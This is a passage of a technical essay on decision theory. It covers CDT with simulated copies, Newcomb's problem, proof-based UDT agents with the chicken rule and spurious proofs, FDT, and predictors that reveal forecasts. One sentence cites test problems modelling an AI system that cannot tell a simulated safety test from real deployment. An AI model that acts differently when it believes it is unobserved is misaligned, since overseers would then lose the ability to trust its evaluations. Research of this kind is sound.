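No coefficient is negative, so Dorothea can model each of Theodora's awakenings as three simulations of herself. Theodora does what the majority of the three do with probability 5/6, and otherwise does the opposite. There are six simulations and one real Dorothea, so generalised thirding gives Dorothea a credence of 6/7 in being simulated.

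If she is the real Dorothea, cooperating costs her 2. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two simulations at that awakening disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). It then changes Theodora's chance of cooperating by 2/3. For this to help, Theodora must also cooperate at her other awakening, which has probability F(p), and the gain is then 3. CDT's margin for cooperating is therefore

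6/7 × 4 × F(p) × p(1 − p) − 1/7 × 2.

Judged in advance, Dorothea's expected payoff is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)², where the square appears because Theodora has to cooperate twice. The slope of this payoff is seven times CDT's margin, as it should be with seven copies. The interesting policies are:

| Chance of cooperating (p) | Expected payoff | Does CDT accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Yes |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 | Yes |
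| about 0.88 | 2.19 | Yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | No |

The best policy is on CDT's list, as the theorem guarantees, but so is the worst, at p ≈ 0.36. The slope is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum, and CDT's margin is zero wherever the slope is. The worst policy is at least unstable. If Dorothea expects to cooperate with probability slightly above 0.36, cooperating looks better than defecting, and she moves towards 0.88.

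Always defecting is more of a problem. If Dorothea expects all her simulations to defect, changing one answer never changes the majority, so she loses nothing by defecting. She would still defect if her expectation were slightly different.

### Smooth dependence with no exact model

In another version of the example, Dorothea takes a medicine that makes her choose at random with probability 0.2, so she actually cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. She believes that the probability of Theodora cooperating on both occasions is also 0.8p + 0.1. Theodora's probability of cooperating on each occasion must then be √(0.8p + 0.1).

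The expected payoff is now 2.1 + 0.8p, so Dorothea does best by always intending to cooperate. But a fixed number of independent draws can produce only polynomials in p, and a square root isn't a polynomial, so no finite set of simulations reproduces Theodora exactly.

As a remedy, Theodora could approximate by running N simulations and putting the proportion that cooperate into her dependence function in place of p. If three out of four cooperate, for example, she uses 0.75. If the true function is continuous, the approximation approaches it everywhere at once as N grows, and the best policies of the approximate problems approach those of the original. With large N, Dorothea is almost certain to be a simulation, but each simulation has very little influence. The two effects balance, leaving a margin of roughly 0.8/(2N + 1) in favour of cooperating. For large enough N, always cooperating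 is the only policy CDT accepts.

However, the approximation has to be sensible. A function can stay close to the true one and still have many tiny ripples, and CDT may accept a policy at the top or bottom of each ripple. Cooper and colleagues show how to place the ripples so that any chosen policy appears in the limit. The ex ante optimal policy is special because it appears in the limit whichever approximation the modeller uses.

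The other remedy is local. CDT considers only small departures from the policy the agent expects to follow, so the simulations need to match F only near that policy. This is possible exactly when F is differentiable there, meaning that it has a definite slope. Suppose Dorothea expects always to cooperate. She can model each awakening as one simulation, with Theodora cooperating with probability 0.949 if the simulation cooperates and 0.527 if it defects. These numbers reproduce the value and the slope of the square root at p = 1. Dorothea's credence in being one of Theodora's two simulations is 2/3, and her expected margin for cooperating is

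2/3 × 1.2 − 1/3 × 1.6 ≈ 0.27.

So CDT accepts the best policy again. But if Dorothea expected to follow a different policy, she would need a different set of simulations. The local model gives the right slope, but it is a poor guess about what Theodora is physically doing.

Cooper and colleagues also propose a rule without simulations, which they call "generalised generalised thirding". It weights each decision point by the expected number of visits and by how strongly behaviour there responds to the agent's policy. The rule works for any differentiable dependence function and accepts the same policies as the local models.

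### Jumps and shared randomness

All these methods fail if the dependence function jumps. In the paper's example, an agent has a bottle of wine. The day before, the predictor poisoned it if the agent had a positive probability of drinking it. Drinking unpoisoned wine is worth 1, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100.

The best policy is never to drink. But an agent that expects to follow this policy knows that the wine is safe, so if it is the real agent, it gains 1 by drinking. The possibility that it is part of the predictor doesn't offset this gain, because whether the wine contains poison makes no difference to an agent that never drinks. So a CDT agent drinks if it has any positive credence in being the real agent.

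Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable theory of self-locating belief avoids this. They call a theory reasonable if the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of itself that may exist, regards its choice as influencing what that copy does, and gives no credence to situations that its policy rules out. These demands are modest, and I don't see which of them a defender of the simulation argument could give up.

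The methods also assume that copies randomise independently. In one example, an agent can pay $1 for either of two boxes, or take neither. The predictor simulates the agent and puts $3 in the box the simulation leaves, choosing at random if the simulation takes neither. If the agent and the simulation each pick a box by tossing separate fair coins, the agent finds the money half the time and gains 50 cents on average. If both use the same random numbers, they always pick the same box, which is then empty, so the best policy is to take neither. A CDT agent would reject that policy because, whatever the simulation does, paying for the box the simulation is less likely to take has a higher expected payoff than taking neither.

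In the tournament's simulator, giving both runs the same random numbers keeps the oracle's guarantee but violates the assumption on which the theorem depends.

### Reading probabilities or sampling actions

A predictor may read the agent's probability p from its source code, or it may run the agent and sample its actions:

```
def read():
    p = probability_of_one(S, "boxes")
    return "one" if p >= 0.5 else "two"

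def sample():
    votes = [S("boxes") for i in range(3)]
    return "one" if votes.count("one") >= 2 else "two"
```

For an agent that never randomises, `read()` and `sample()` always agree, and they can be equivalent even when it does. Under Aaronson's rule, for example, the predictor reads p and fills the box with that probability, which is equivalent to running a single simulation. The difference matters when the predictor applies a rule that no finite sample could carry out, such as a sharp threshold.

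`read()` predicts the agent's more likely action, so an agent can exploit it by one-boxing just often enough to keep the box full. A tie counts as one-boxing, so the best policy is to one-box with probability p = 1/2, for an expected payoff of $1,000,500. If the threshold were "more than 1/2", there would be no best policy, because the agent could always gain a little by moving p closer to 1/2.

Neal mentions the option of counting a one-box forecast as correct whenever p is at least 1/2, and by that standard this predictor is never wrong. If the agent has settled on p = 1/2, though, the forecast matches what it actually does only half the time. Such an agent also knows that the box is full before it tosses the coin, so it learns nothing about the contents from the toss.

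The same policy does badly against `sample()`. Three fair coins give a one-box majority only half the time, so the expected payoff falls to $500,500. The best policy is the one that Neal calculated, with p at about 0.99983. More simulations make the majority more reliable and leave more room for two-boxing:

| Predictor | Best p | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One simulation | 1 | $1,000,000 |
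| Majority of 3 | 0.99983 | $1,000,000.08 |
| Majority of 11 | 0.946 | $1,000,045 |
| Majority of 101 | 0.703 | $1,000,287 |
| Reads p, threshold 1/2 | 0.5 | $1,000,500 |

The agent does better because the copies can act differently. On the rare occasions when the real agent takes both boxes, most of the simulations have still taken one. Neal thinks some arguments for one-boxing are based on the idea that the real and simulated participants are a single person who necessarily makes the same choice, and he concludes that they aren't. The example refutes that idea for agents that randomise separately, but not for an agent whose copies all run the same deterministic code.

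EDT and CDT agree on how to evaluate the two actions here. Neal assumes that participants learn about the other copies from the probability they choose, and learn nothing more from the outcome of their own random draw. He imagines a predictor that can't measure or simulate a brain perfectly, so it runs several simulations with random variation in place of the missing detail. He doesn't analyse what happens if the variation also affects how the simulated participants reason, for instance by distracting one of them while they think about decision theory.

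A predictor that reads probabilities raises a difficulty for the simulation argument even without a threshold. It might run the agent's reasoning once and record the probabilities without drawing an action. An agent in that run seems to be choosing a whole policy, which is then fed directly into the dependence function. Cooper and colleagues consider giving CDT beliefs of this kind but reject the idea, using another version of the game in which one of two boxes contains $3.

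In this version the predictor in effect runs four simulations and leaves both boxes empty unless all four agree. The agent's best policy is to pay for a box less than 5 percent of the time and, when it does, to choose one box about four times as often as the other. Suppose it favours box 1. As the real agent, it would rather take box 2, because the predictor is more likely to have put the money there. If its choice went directly into the dependence function, it would again prefer box 2, since a firm forecast of box 2 puts the money in box 1, which the real agent chooses more often. CDT therefore can't accept the best policy, but it does accept it if the agent instead thinks of itself as one of four sampled simulations.

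The modeller therefore has to treat the agent as supplying single actions, even when the real predictor reads the agent's action probabilities. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) handles predictors that read probabilities differently, by letting a player give up some payoff to simulate the other player's mixed strategy.

### Bad policies that CDT also accepts

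The theorem guarantees that the best policy is on CDT's list, but the list may be longer. With a majority of three simulations, CDT accepts not only always two-boxing and Neal's best policy, but also a policy between them:

| Chance of one-boxing (p) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 |
| about 0.00017 | $999.92 |
| about 0.99983 | $1,000,000.08 |

The middle policy is the worst. An agent that knows only that its policy is ratifiable can't tell whether it will receive a million dollars or a thousand.

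Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, put this in terms of optimisation. In a game where all the choices belong to copies of one player, the expected payoff is a polynomial in the player's probabilities. The policies that CDT accepts under generalised thirding are exactly the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points of this polynomial, which are the points that satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum. Methods that repeatedly take a small step uphill can find such points approximately. Finding the best policy is NP-hard even when the player has only one information set, so probably no method can do it efficiently in every case.

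In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 61 test problems, some of which model an AI system that can't tell a simulated safety test from real use. A commercial solver searching for the true optimum failed on all but the smallest problems. Among methods that search only for policies acceptable under CDT, regret matching methods always did at least as well as ordinary gradient ascent and often reached higher payoffs. Which acceptable policy an agent finds therefore depends on its search method.

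Telling the agent to choose the best policy on the list would require it to calculate in advance what each policy is worth. An agent that can do this could have chosen the best policy without the credences.

### Credences chosen to fit the answer

The agent's credence in being simulated also depends on details that the dependence function F leaves out. A predictor that runs ten simulations and ignores nine has the same F as one that runs a single simulation, but it raises that credence from 1/2 to 10/11. CDT's margin for one-boxing then falls from $499,500 to about $90,800, though CDT still accepts the same policies. If the modeller knows only F, there is no fact about which credence is right.

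Generalised generalised thirding has the same freedom. In the square-root version of the twin example, Cooper and colleagues use weights that give Dorothea a credence of 1/6 in being herself, whereas the local model gives her 1/3. Both make CDT accept cooperation. They say they are looking for beliefs that justify good policies, but they require that these beliefs not depend on the payoffs, which prevents the crudest kind of fitting. If a predictor really runs three simulations, an agent has independent grounds for thinking it may be one of them. But if the simulations are posited only because a polynomial has the right coefficients, the main reason to adopt the credence is that it leads to the right action.

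The method also relies on the modeller to choose the right dependence function, just as conditional simulation relies on the modeller to place the oracle calls correctly. In Nozick's case of the unknown father, the modeller could make the probability of the harmful gene increase linearly with the probability that the son chooses an academic career. This function passes the polynomial test, and CDT would then recommend baseball. To avoid this, the modeller needs a reason other than the test to make the gene's dependence function constant.

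## Solving the problem by proof, without running the predictor

So far the modeller has had to tell the agent what depends on its choice, by placing oracle calls or picking a dependence function. An agent can also deduce the dependence by reading the world program. As in the simulation model, the agent can inspect the predictor's code, but instead of running it, the agent looks for a proof of what the world program pays if S returns "one" and another proof of what it pays if S returns "two".

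Solving the problem by proof suits the predictor Yudkowsky had in mind in 2009, which reasons about the agent's program without fully simulating it. *notes on can you control the past* describes such an Omega, which reasons accurately about the result of the person's decision algorithm. That algorithm is much smaller than the whole person with all their memories.

Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, writes Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has code of its own:

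```
def world():
    prediction = forecast()      # always returns what S returns
    opaque = 1000000 if prediction == "one" else 0
    choice = S("boxes")
    return opaque if choice == "one" else opaque + 1000
```

`forecast()` returns the same output as S, but its code might look nothing like S, for example because an optimising compiler has rewritten it. An agent that only searched the text for calls to S would find just `S("boxes")`, treat the forecast as fixed, and take both boxes. An agent that can prove that `forecast()` and `S("boxes")` return the same value will substitute the same answer for both and take one box.

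Dai's definition of logical consequences in *Towards a New Decision Theory* covers this case, because `forecast()` is equivalent to S, though written differently. It also covers weaker relationships. Dai mentions a program that returns only the first bit of S's output, and one that agrees with S on only some inputs. Partial agreement is enough for Newcomb's problem as long as the two programs agree on the input "boxes".

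### Counterfactual mugging with an imperfect predictor

Dai's program for counterfactual mugging shows what the agent has to find out about a predictor's code:

```
def mugging(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "heads":
        if S("heads") == "pay":
            balance -= 100
    if coin == "tails":
        if Omega_Predict(S, "heads") == "pay":
            balance += 10000
    return balance
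```

On tails, the payoff depends on S only through `Omega_Predict`, so the agent has to judge how accurate that function is. Suppose it is right with probability a, about agents that pay and agents that refuse alike. Averaged over the coin, the balances are:

- paying: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000 × a) = 50 + 5,000 × a
- refusing: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000 × (1 − a)) = 5,100 − 5,000 × a

Paying is better when 10,000 × a > 5,050, so a must be above 0.505.

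| Accuracy (a) | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $2,550 | $2,600 |
| 0.505 | $2,575 | $2,575 |
| 0.9 | $4,550 | $600 |
| 1 | $5,050 | $100 |

Dai's condition is that returning "pay" must make a forecast of "pay" sufficiently more likely. An increase of one percentage point is worth 0.5 × 0.01 × $10,000 = $50, which is exactly the average cost of paying, so the increase has to be larger than one percentage point. Suppose 90 percent of people would pay, and `Omega_Predict` returns "pay" for everybody. It is right 90 percent of the time, but nothing S returns can affect its forecast, so S should refuse. The agent can discover this by reading the code, but not from the overall success rate.

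Dai left the reading of code to the unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine". The work that followed put formal proof in its place.

### An agent that looks for proofs

In 2010 Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, described an agent that searches for proofs about the payoff the world program returns. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), which he worked out with Nesov, gives a cleaner version.

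The proofs are in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers. PA can express claims about programs by coding the programs as numbers. An assumption of the model is that PA is sound, meaning that everything provable in PA is true.

The model gives the agent a provability oracle, which reports whether PA proves a given statement, so the agent doesn't have to search endlessly for a proof. A halting oracle can do this job, because PA proves a statement exactly when a program that checks every possible proof for that statement eventually stops. This isn't circular, even though the statements are about an agent that itself calls the oracle, because the oracle only has to determine whether an ordinary proof search stops. The proofs in PA seem to need only the assumption that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question.

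The provability oracle answers the agent's questions about proofs, whereas an action oracle is part of the world program and returns the agent's action, "one" or "two". If the agent asks the provability oracle whether PA proves that it will take one box, the answer is no. The answer is also no if it asks about taking both.

The agent has three steps:

1. For each action, ask whether PA proves that S will not take it. If so, take that action immediately.
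2. For each action, find a payoff u such that PA proves "if S takes this action, `world()` returns u". If there is no such payoff for some action, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff found in step 2.

Step 1 is called the "chicken rule", or "playing chicken with the universe". If PA proves that the agent won't take an action, the agent takes that action, making the proved statement false. Nesov formulated the rule explicitly in April 2011. The rule requires the agent's code to refer to the agent itself, which is possible because a program can contain a description of its own text.

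### Why it takes one box

The original proof uses the world program with two calls to S, and has two lemmas. The first is that PA proves both of these statements:

- if S returns "one", `world()` returns 1,000,000
- if S returns "two", `world()` returns 1,000

To prove them, put the answer in place of both calls and follow the remaining lines. Nothing in S's own code is needed.

The other lemma is that PA proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose it also proved that `world()` returns 42 if S returns "one". The payoff can't be both 42 and 1,000,000, so PA would prove that S does not return "one". Step 1 would then make the agent take that action, so PA would have proved something false, which is impossible if PA is sound.

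Step 1 therefore never takes effect. Step 2 finds that taking one box yields exactly $1,000,000 and taking both yields exactly $1,000, so step 3 returns "one". In the real run both calls return "one", so the box is full.

A reader asked what the proofs were for, when a program that always returns "one" solves Newcomb's problem just as well. cousin_it replied that the same agent works for many different world programs. If the second line calls `forecast()`, the argument needs only one more step, a proof that `forecast()` and `S("boxes")` return the same thing. In Nozick's case of the unknown father, if `world()` returns an average over the two possible genes, PA proves that an academic career yields slightly more utility. The modeller still has to write a correct world program, but no longer has to mark which lines depend on the agent.

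PA can't prove that this agent one-boxes. If it proved that S returns "one", it would also prove that S doesn't return "two", and step 1 would then make S return "two". The proof therefore has to use a stronger system, such as standard set theory, which can prove that PA is sound. The designer can know what the agent will do, but the agent, reasoning in PA, can't find out before it acts. Not knowing allows it to compare two actions even though only one of them is logically possible.

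### Spurious proofs

The chicken rule looks perverse, but it exists because of what "if" means in logic. "If X then Y" counts as true whenever X is false. So if the agent takes both boxes, the statement "if S returns 'one', `world()` returns 0" is true, and so is the same statement with any other amount.

*Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) describes what could happen without the rule. The agent might first find this statement about one-boxing, along with the correct statement that taking both boxes pays $1,000. It would then take both boxes, which makes the statement about one-boxing true. A spurious proof is a valid proof that shows something about an action only because the agent doesn't take that action.

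A more truthful source of mathematical claims wouldn't help. A commenter on the 2010 version imagined a world that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and an agent whose mathematical intuition is 99 percent confident that if it takes action 1 it gets 1, and that if it takes action 2 it gets 5. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, which is 995 less than action 1 would have paid. Both claims are still true, the first because the agent doesn't take action 1.

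Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows that a natural-looking agent can fall into this trap. The argument uses Löb's theorem, which states that if PA proves "if PA proves X, then X", then PA proves X. Benson-Tilsen's example is a choice between payoffs of 5 and 10, but the argument carries over to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent has no step 1 and tries possible payoffs in a fixed order that it knows. For taking both boxes it tries $1,000 first, and for taking one box it tries $0 first. PA can then reason as follows:

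1. PA proves that taking both boxes pays $1,000, so the agent finds that payoff.
2. Suppose PA proves that S returns "two". Then PA also proves that S doesn't return "one".
3. It follows that PA proves "if S returns 'one', `world()` returns 0". That is the first payoff the agent tries for one box, so it stops looking.
4. The agent compares $1,000 with $0 and returns "two".

So if PA proves that S returns "two", then S returns "two". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that S returns "two", and since PA is sound, the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

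The outcome depends on the order of the search. With two actions and no ties, Benson-Tilsen's general result implies that the agent takes the worse action if its true payoff and the first payoff tried for it are both higher than the first payoff tried for the better action. That happens here, because the first two payoffs are both $1,000 and the third is $0. To be sure of taking the best action whatever the true payoffs are, the agent must begin with the highest possible payoff for every action. If PA then ruled out an action, the agent would at once find a spurious proof that this action pays the maximum. It would take that action, or another that PA had also ruled out, which would make PA unsound. So if PA is sound, it cannot rule out any action, and searching in this order works like the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen proves that no other order gives the same guarantee.

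The algorithm in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) uses this order, so it has no separate step 1. It goes through the payoffs from best to worst and returns the first action it finds that PA proves will yield the payoff being considered. In Newcomb's problem, it finds no proof that either action yields $1,001,000. It then finds a proof that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and returns "one".

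Benson-Tilsen isn't satisfied with the rule, because an agent that follows it deliberately sabotages its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. One alternative is to have the agent very rarely act at random, so that no action is strictly impossible. cousin_it objected that this works as intended only if all copies of the agent randomise together, which isn't realistic when the copies are separate players.

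### Limits on proof length

The agent in cousin_it's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) considers only proofs up to a maximum length, then takes the action with the highest payoff it has found. It therefore doesn't need a provability oracle, which nobody can build. An ordinary computer could run the agent, though cousin_it admits that it is completely impractical.

cousin_it's defence of this agent is that the theorem it acts on must turn out to be true in the intended sense, since the agent makes the premise true by acting. A commenter filled in the rest. If the agent proved two different payoffs for one action, it could derive a contradiction from that action, and from a contradiction it could derive any payoff at all. It would then take that action for the sake of an enormous payoff, and arithmetic would be inconsistent.

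This defence assumes that the limit is high enough for the extra derivations, but the world program doesn't determine what the limit should be. cousin_it later called the limit a "magic constant". If it is too low, the agent misses the proofs it needs. If an agent has no limit and stops at the first payoff it finds for each action, it may stop at a spurious one.

Nesov's 2012 post gives a finite version of the chicken rule. Let L be the length of the longest proof that the agent needs. If a spurious proof of length L or less existed alongside the natural one, combining them in PA would give a proof, only slightly longer than 2L, that the agent doesn't take the action. So the agent first checks all proofs up to that length, and if one proves that it doesn't take some action, it takes that action. Because PA is sound, the agent never finds a proof that it doesn't take an action it then takes,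 so no such spurious proof exists.

This gives the same guarantee as the oracle, but the programmer has to know L. The commenter endoself pointed out that the length of the preliminary check is part of the agent's code, so increasing it could also increase L. Nesov agreed, and said that L has to be a bound that still holds after the change. Finding such a bound is easy in Newcomb's problem with two calls to S, because the natural proofs don't refer to the agent's code. It may be much harder with a `forecast()` that analyses that code line by line.

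Preferring short proofs doesn't stop an agent from acting on spurious ones. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), an agent accepts a proof from outside and acts on it if it is valid. Action 1 pays 5 and action 2 pays 10. A malicious program searches for a proof that action 1 pays 5 and that anything else pays at most 5. If it finds one, the agent takes action 1 and the claim comes true, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Adding a long calculation to the branch that pays 10 lengthens the natural proof, which has to follow the calculation, but not the spurious proof, which skips that branch. An agent that begins with the actions likely to have short proofs could be misled in this way even without a malicious program.

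Another proposal was to reject "if X then Y" as spurious when PA has a shorter proof that X is false. cousin_it answered that he could defeat any such test by altering the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* has a case that doesn't require tampering:

```
def world():
    if S() == 1:
        return 10 if PA_is_consistent else 0
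    return 5

def S():
    if provable("S() == 1 implies world() == 10"):
        return 1
    return 2
```

PA is consistent, so action 1 should yield 10, but PA proves that it yields 0. S returns 1 only if PA proves the statement in quotation marks. In that case PA also proves that S returns 1, and hence that `world()` returns 10 and that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. This argument works within PA, so PA proves that if S returns 1, then PA is inconsistent and the payoff is 0. The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5. PA has no proof that S avoids action 1, so a test based on proof length has nothing to compare.

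### Translation into provability logic

Provability logic makes these arguments much shorter. It is a system of rules for the symbol □, where □X means "PA proves X", and Löb's theorem is one of the rules. Let o stand for "S returns 'one'" and m for "`world()` returns 1,000,000". Consider a simple agent that takes one box if PA proves that this yields the million, and otherwise takes both. With two calls to S in the world program, the code of the two programs gives:

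- world: m is true exactly when o is true
- agent: o is true exactly when □(o → m) is true

Replacing m with o turns the agent's line into "o is true exactly when □(o → o) is true". PA proves o → o, so o is true and the agent takes one box.

The same method works for more complicated agents. If o appears on the right-hand side only inside boxes, a theorem guarantees a solution without o, and a computer can work out whether that solution is true. An ordinary program can therefore calculate what an agent with an oracle would do.

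The notation also separates running a program from reasoning about it. The world program may run S, so o can appear outside the box in the world program's line. The agent can't run the world program without running itself again, so o and m appear only inside a box in the agent's line.

Researchers have written a Haskell program that does these calculations for the best-payoff-first agent. They tried it on a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor fills the opaque box exactly when PA proves that the agent will take one box. In the world's line, □o replaces o as the condition for filling the box. The program's output contradicted a proof about this case that the researchers had written on a whiteboard, and they then found a mistake in the proof. The agent finds no proof that helps, and takes whatever default action its programmer gave it.

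The opaque box is empty whichever default the programmer chose. Suppose PA proved that the agent takes one box. PA would then also prove, spuriously, that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000. Since the agent looks for the highest payoff first, it would find this proof and take both boxes, and PA would have proved something false. So if an agent is safe from spurious proofs, a predictor limited to the same proofs cannot prove that the agent takes one box.

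That is awkward for Yudkowsky's reading, in which Omega reasons about the agent's code. To forecast one-boxing by proof, Omega must be able to prove something about S that the agent's own formal system can't. The agent must also be able to prove, in its weaker system, that Omega's answer will match its choice. Predictors weaker than the agent raise other difficulties.

### When there is no proof to find

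Soares and Fallenstein point out that the method identifies the best action only if there is a proof that this action leads to a good outcome. In a world that rewards action 1 if Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent and action 2 otherwise, PA can't prove a payoff for either, and the agent in cousin_it's model gives up. A reader suggested giving a payoff of 0 to any action without a proof. cousin_it agreed that this would run, but was reluctant to call the resulting choice optimal.

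Most descriptions of Newcomb's problem give the agent the predictor's track record but not its code, so the agent can't prove that `forecast()` matches S. Even a hundred correct forecasts out of a hundred are only good evidence that it does.

Known error rates are easier to handle. If an assistant reverses a perfect forecast a quarter of the time, `world()` can return the average payoff, and PA can prove what this is for each choice. But an agent that doesn't know what the predictor's code computes needs probabilities for mathematical statements, and the chicken rule doesn't carry over neatly to these. An agent can't calculate its expected payoff given an action if it assigns that action probability zero. The obvious fix is to take any such action at once, but Benson-Tilsen notes that in one framework this may only raise the probability from zero to an infinitesimal.

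The method can also give wrong answers about other programs. Soares and Fallenstein consider three actions, High, Med and Low, which pay 3, 2 and 1, and use their algorithm to evaluate which action would be best for a program that always returns Low. PA proves that this program never returns Med, so it also proves, spuriously, that returning Med would pay 3. If the algorithm considers Med before High, it recommends Med. The algorithm avoids this mistake when it evaluates itself, because it would then act on the spurious proof and refute PA. Since this safeguard depends on the algorithm evaluating itself, it is a narrow basis for a general account of what would happen if a program did something else.

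The proof method is similarly limited in games. Two identical agents in a symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate, and this case is no harder than the two calls to S in Newcomb's problem. But cousin_it had only partial solutions for different algorithms, and "no foothold at all" for players with different payoffs. Even if two agents differ only in the order in which step 1 considers the actions, neither may be able to prove what its own cooperation would lead to, and at least one of them gives up.

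### Functional decision theory as a search over programs

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares developed from these ideas, tells an agent to ask which output of its decision function would have the best consequences. More recent work on FDT turns this into a search over programs. The world program takes the agent's policy as an input:

```
def world(policy):
    prediction = policy()
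    opaque = 1000000 if prediction == "one" else 0
    choice = policy()
    return opaque if choice == "one" else opaque + 1000
```

The agent runs `world(policy)` for each candidate policy and keeps the one that pays most. Each run involves a program that actually returns "one" or "two", so no premise is false and the agent doesn't need a chicken rule. On this account, a CDT agent goes wrong mainly by assuming a different world program, in which something overwrites `choice` after the second call without the predictor's knowledge. For example, a cosmic ray might flip a bit in a one-boxing agent's hardware at the last moment, and the agent would then collect $1,001,000.

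This is the clearest way to write the problem down, because the modeller puts `policy` in both places. That is the same help that cousin_it's agent got from the oracle calls in 2009, and *Controlling Constant Programs* had already warned against relying on it. If the world program takes the agent's action as an input but calls `forecast()` for the prediction, an agent that varies only the input will take both boxes. Nesov's advice was to fill in every input, discard the record of where the inputs had been, and make the agent work out the dependence again from the finished program. Benson-Tilsen likewise observes that comparing policies would give the right values without any spurious proofs. The reason for studying the harder version is to understand agents that can recognise other copies of themselves by deduction.

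*Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* treats this recognition as a separate ability. Its agent has a Simulator, which runs code for a limited number of steps, and a Correlator, which looks for proofs that two programs return the same output. If the agent had only a Simulator and too few steps to finish running `forecast()`, it would have to treat the forecast as unknown but fixed, much as CDT does. With a Correlator, it might connect the forecast to its own choice. Rice's theorem rules out a Correlator that succeeds for every pair of programs, and how well one could do on deliberately disguised code is an open question.

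*On Functional Decision Theory* questions whether an agent needs to suppose a mathematical falsehood. The agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box" instead of imagining that a fixed function returns something it doesn't. That may be untrue, but it isn't contradictory, because such agents are possible. The suggestion works well for `Omega_Predict(S, "heads")`, which takes the agent's code as an input, because a different kind of agent would supply different code. It is less useful for `forecast()`, which has no input and would return the same answer for every agent.

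## Testing the model when the agent sees or computes the prediction

In all the versions so far, the agent chooses without learning the forecast. A simple test for any model of a predictor is to pass the forecast to the agent and check whether it can still be right:

```
def world():
    prediction = ...
    opaque = 1000000 if prediction == "one" else 0
    choice = S(prediction)
    return opaque if choice == "one" else opaque + 1000
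```

A run of this program is consistent if `choice` equals `prediction`. So the predictor needs a value that S returns when S receives that same value as input. For some agents there is no such value. A contrarian agent does the opposite of whatever prediction it sees:

| Prediction shown | Contrarian's choice | Is the prediction right? |
|---|---|---|
| One box | Both boxes | No |
| Both boxes | One box | No |

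Even a predictor with unlimited power can't show the contrarian a correct prediction, because there are only two possible predictions and the contrarian would falsify either one. The predictor may still know what the contrarian will do. It could show the contrarian "one box" and seal the correct prediction, "both boxes", in an envelope.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) concludes that with such an agent, either the predictor isn't accurate or it doesn't share its prediction. The survey is about agents that are part of the world they reason about, where this kind of problem is common. In one of its examples, a mapmaker has to draw the route of an unfinished road, but the builders will see the map and deliberately build a different route.

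### How the oracle and the simulation fail

With `prediction = oracle()`, the guarantee requires the oracle to return what S will choose after seeing the oracle's answer. No answer meets this requirement for the contrarian, so the world program has no defined result. cousin_it's tournament avoids the problem by never showing the agent the oracle's answer.

The simulation model fails differently. To copy the agent's situation exactly, the simulated run needs the same input as the real one, and that input is the prediction that the simulation is supposed to produce:

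```
def forecast():
    return S(forecast())
```

Each call starts another, and the program never ends. In most programming languages this happens even if S ignores its input and always takes one box, because the program computes the input before it runs S. Endless recursion therefore doesn't show that a correct prediction is impossible. The modeller can stop the recursion by giving the simulation a made-up input, for example `prediction = S("one")`. The contrarian then returns "two" in the simulation, receives "two" as input in the real run and takes one box, so the program ends with a wrong prediction.

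A predictor can be correct about some agents if it announces a probability instead of an action. In the 2009 thread on *Formalizing Newcomb's*, cousin_it proposed an agent that finds out the probability p that Omega assigns to one-boxing, then one-boxes with probability 1 − p. JGWeissman replied that this leads to an infinite regress from p to 1 − p and back. But at p = 1/2 the two probabilities are equal, so the announced probability is correct. Another agent one-boxes for certain if p is 1/2 or less, and otherwise two-boxes for certain. No value of p is correct for this agent, and reflective oracles deal with such cases by randomising their answers.

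### An agent with its own scanner

An agent can be contrarian even if the predictor keeps the forecast secret. In cousin_it's argument against the terminating type of Omega, the agent builds its own copy of the scanner, points it at itself and does the opposite of what it reports:

```
def S(boxes):
    return "two" if scan(S, boxes) == "one" else "one"
```

S works like Turing's program D, except that it chooses boxes. If `scan` always finishes, S also finishes and makes the choice that `scan` didn't predict. brianm replies that a nearly perfect scanner is good enough. That seems right for people, who have no such scanner of their own.

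Unlike the case where the predictor shows its forecast, this one has a correct prediction, because S returns a definite output. `scan` can't produce that prediction, but a more powerful predictor could by running S to the end, including the scanner. Whether the agent can defy the predictor therefore depends on which of them can compute the other.

### Transparent boxes

In a variant by the AI researcher Gary Drescher, both boxes are transparent. The agent sees whether the million is there before choosing, and its policy must cover both cases. Like CDT, EDT takes both boxes here, because once the agent has seen the contents, its choice gives it no further evidence about them.

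Suppose that the million is in the box exactly when the agent will in fact take one box. The four policies that don't randomise then have these consistent outcomes:

| Sees full box | Sees empty box | Consistent outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | Full box, $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | Empty box, $1,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | Full box, $1,000,000, or empty box, $1,000 |
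| Both boxes | One box | None |

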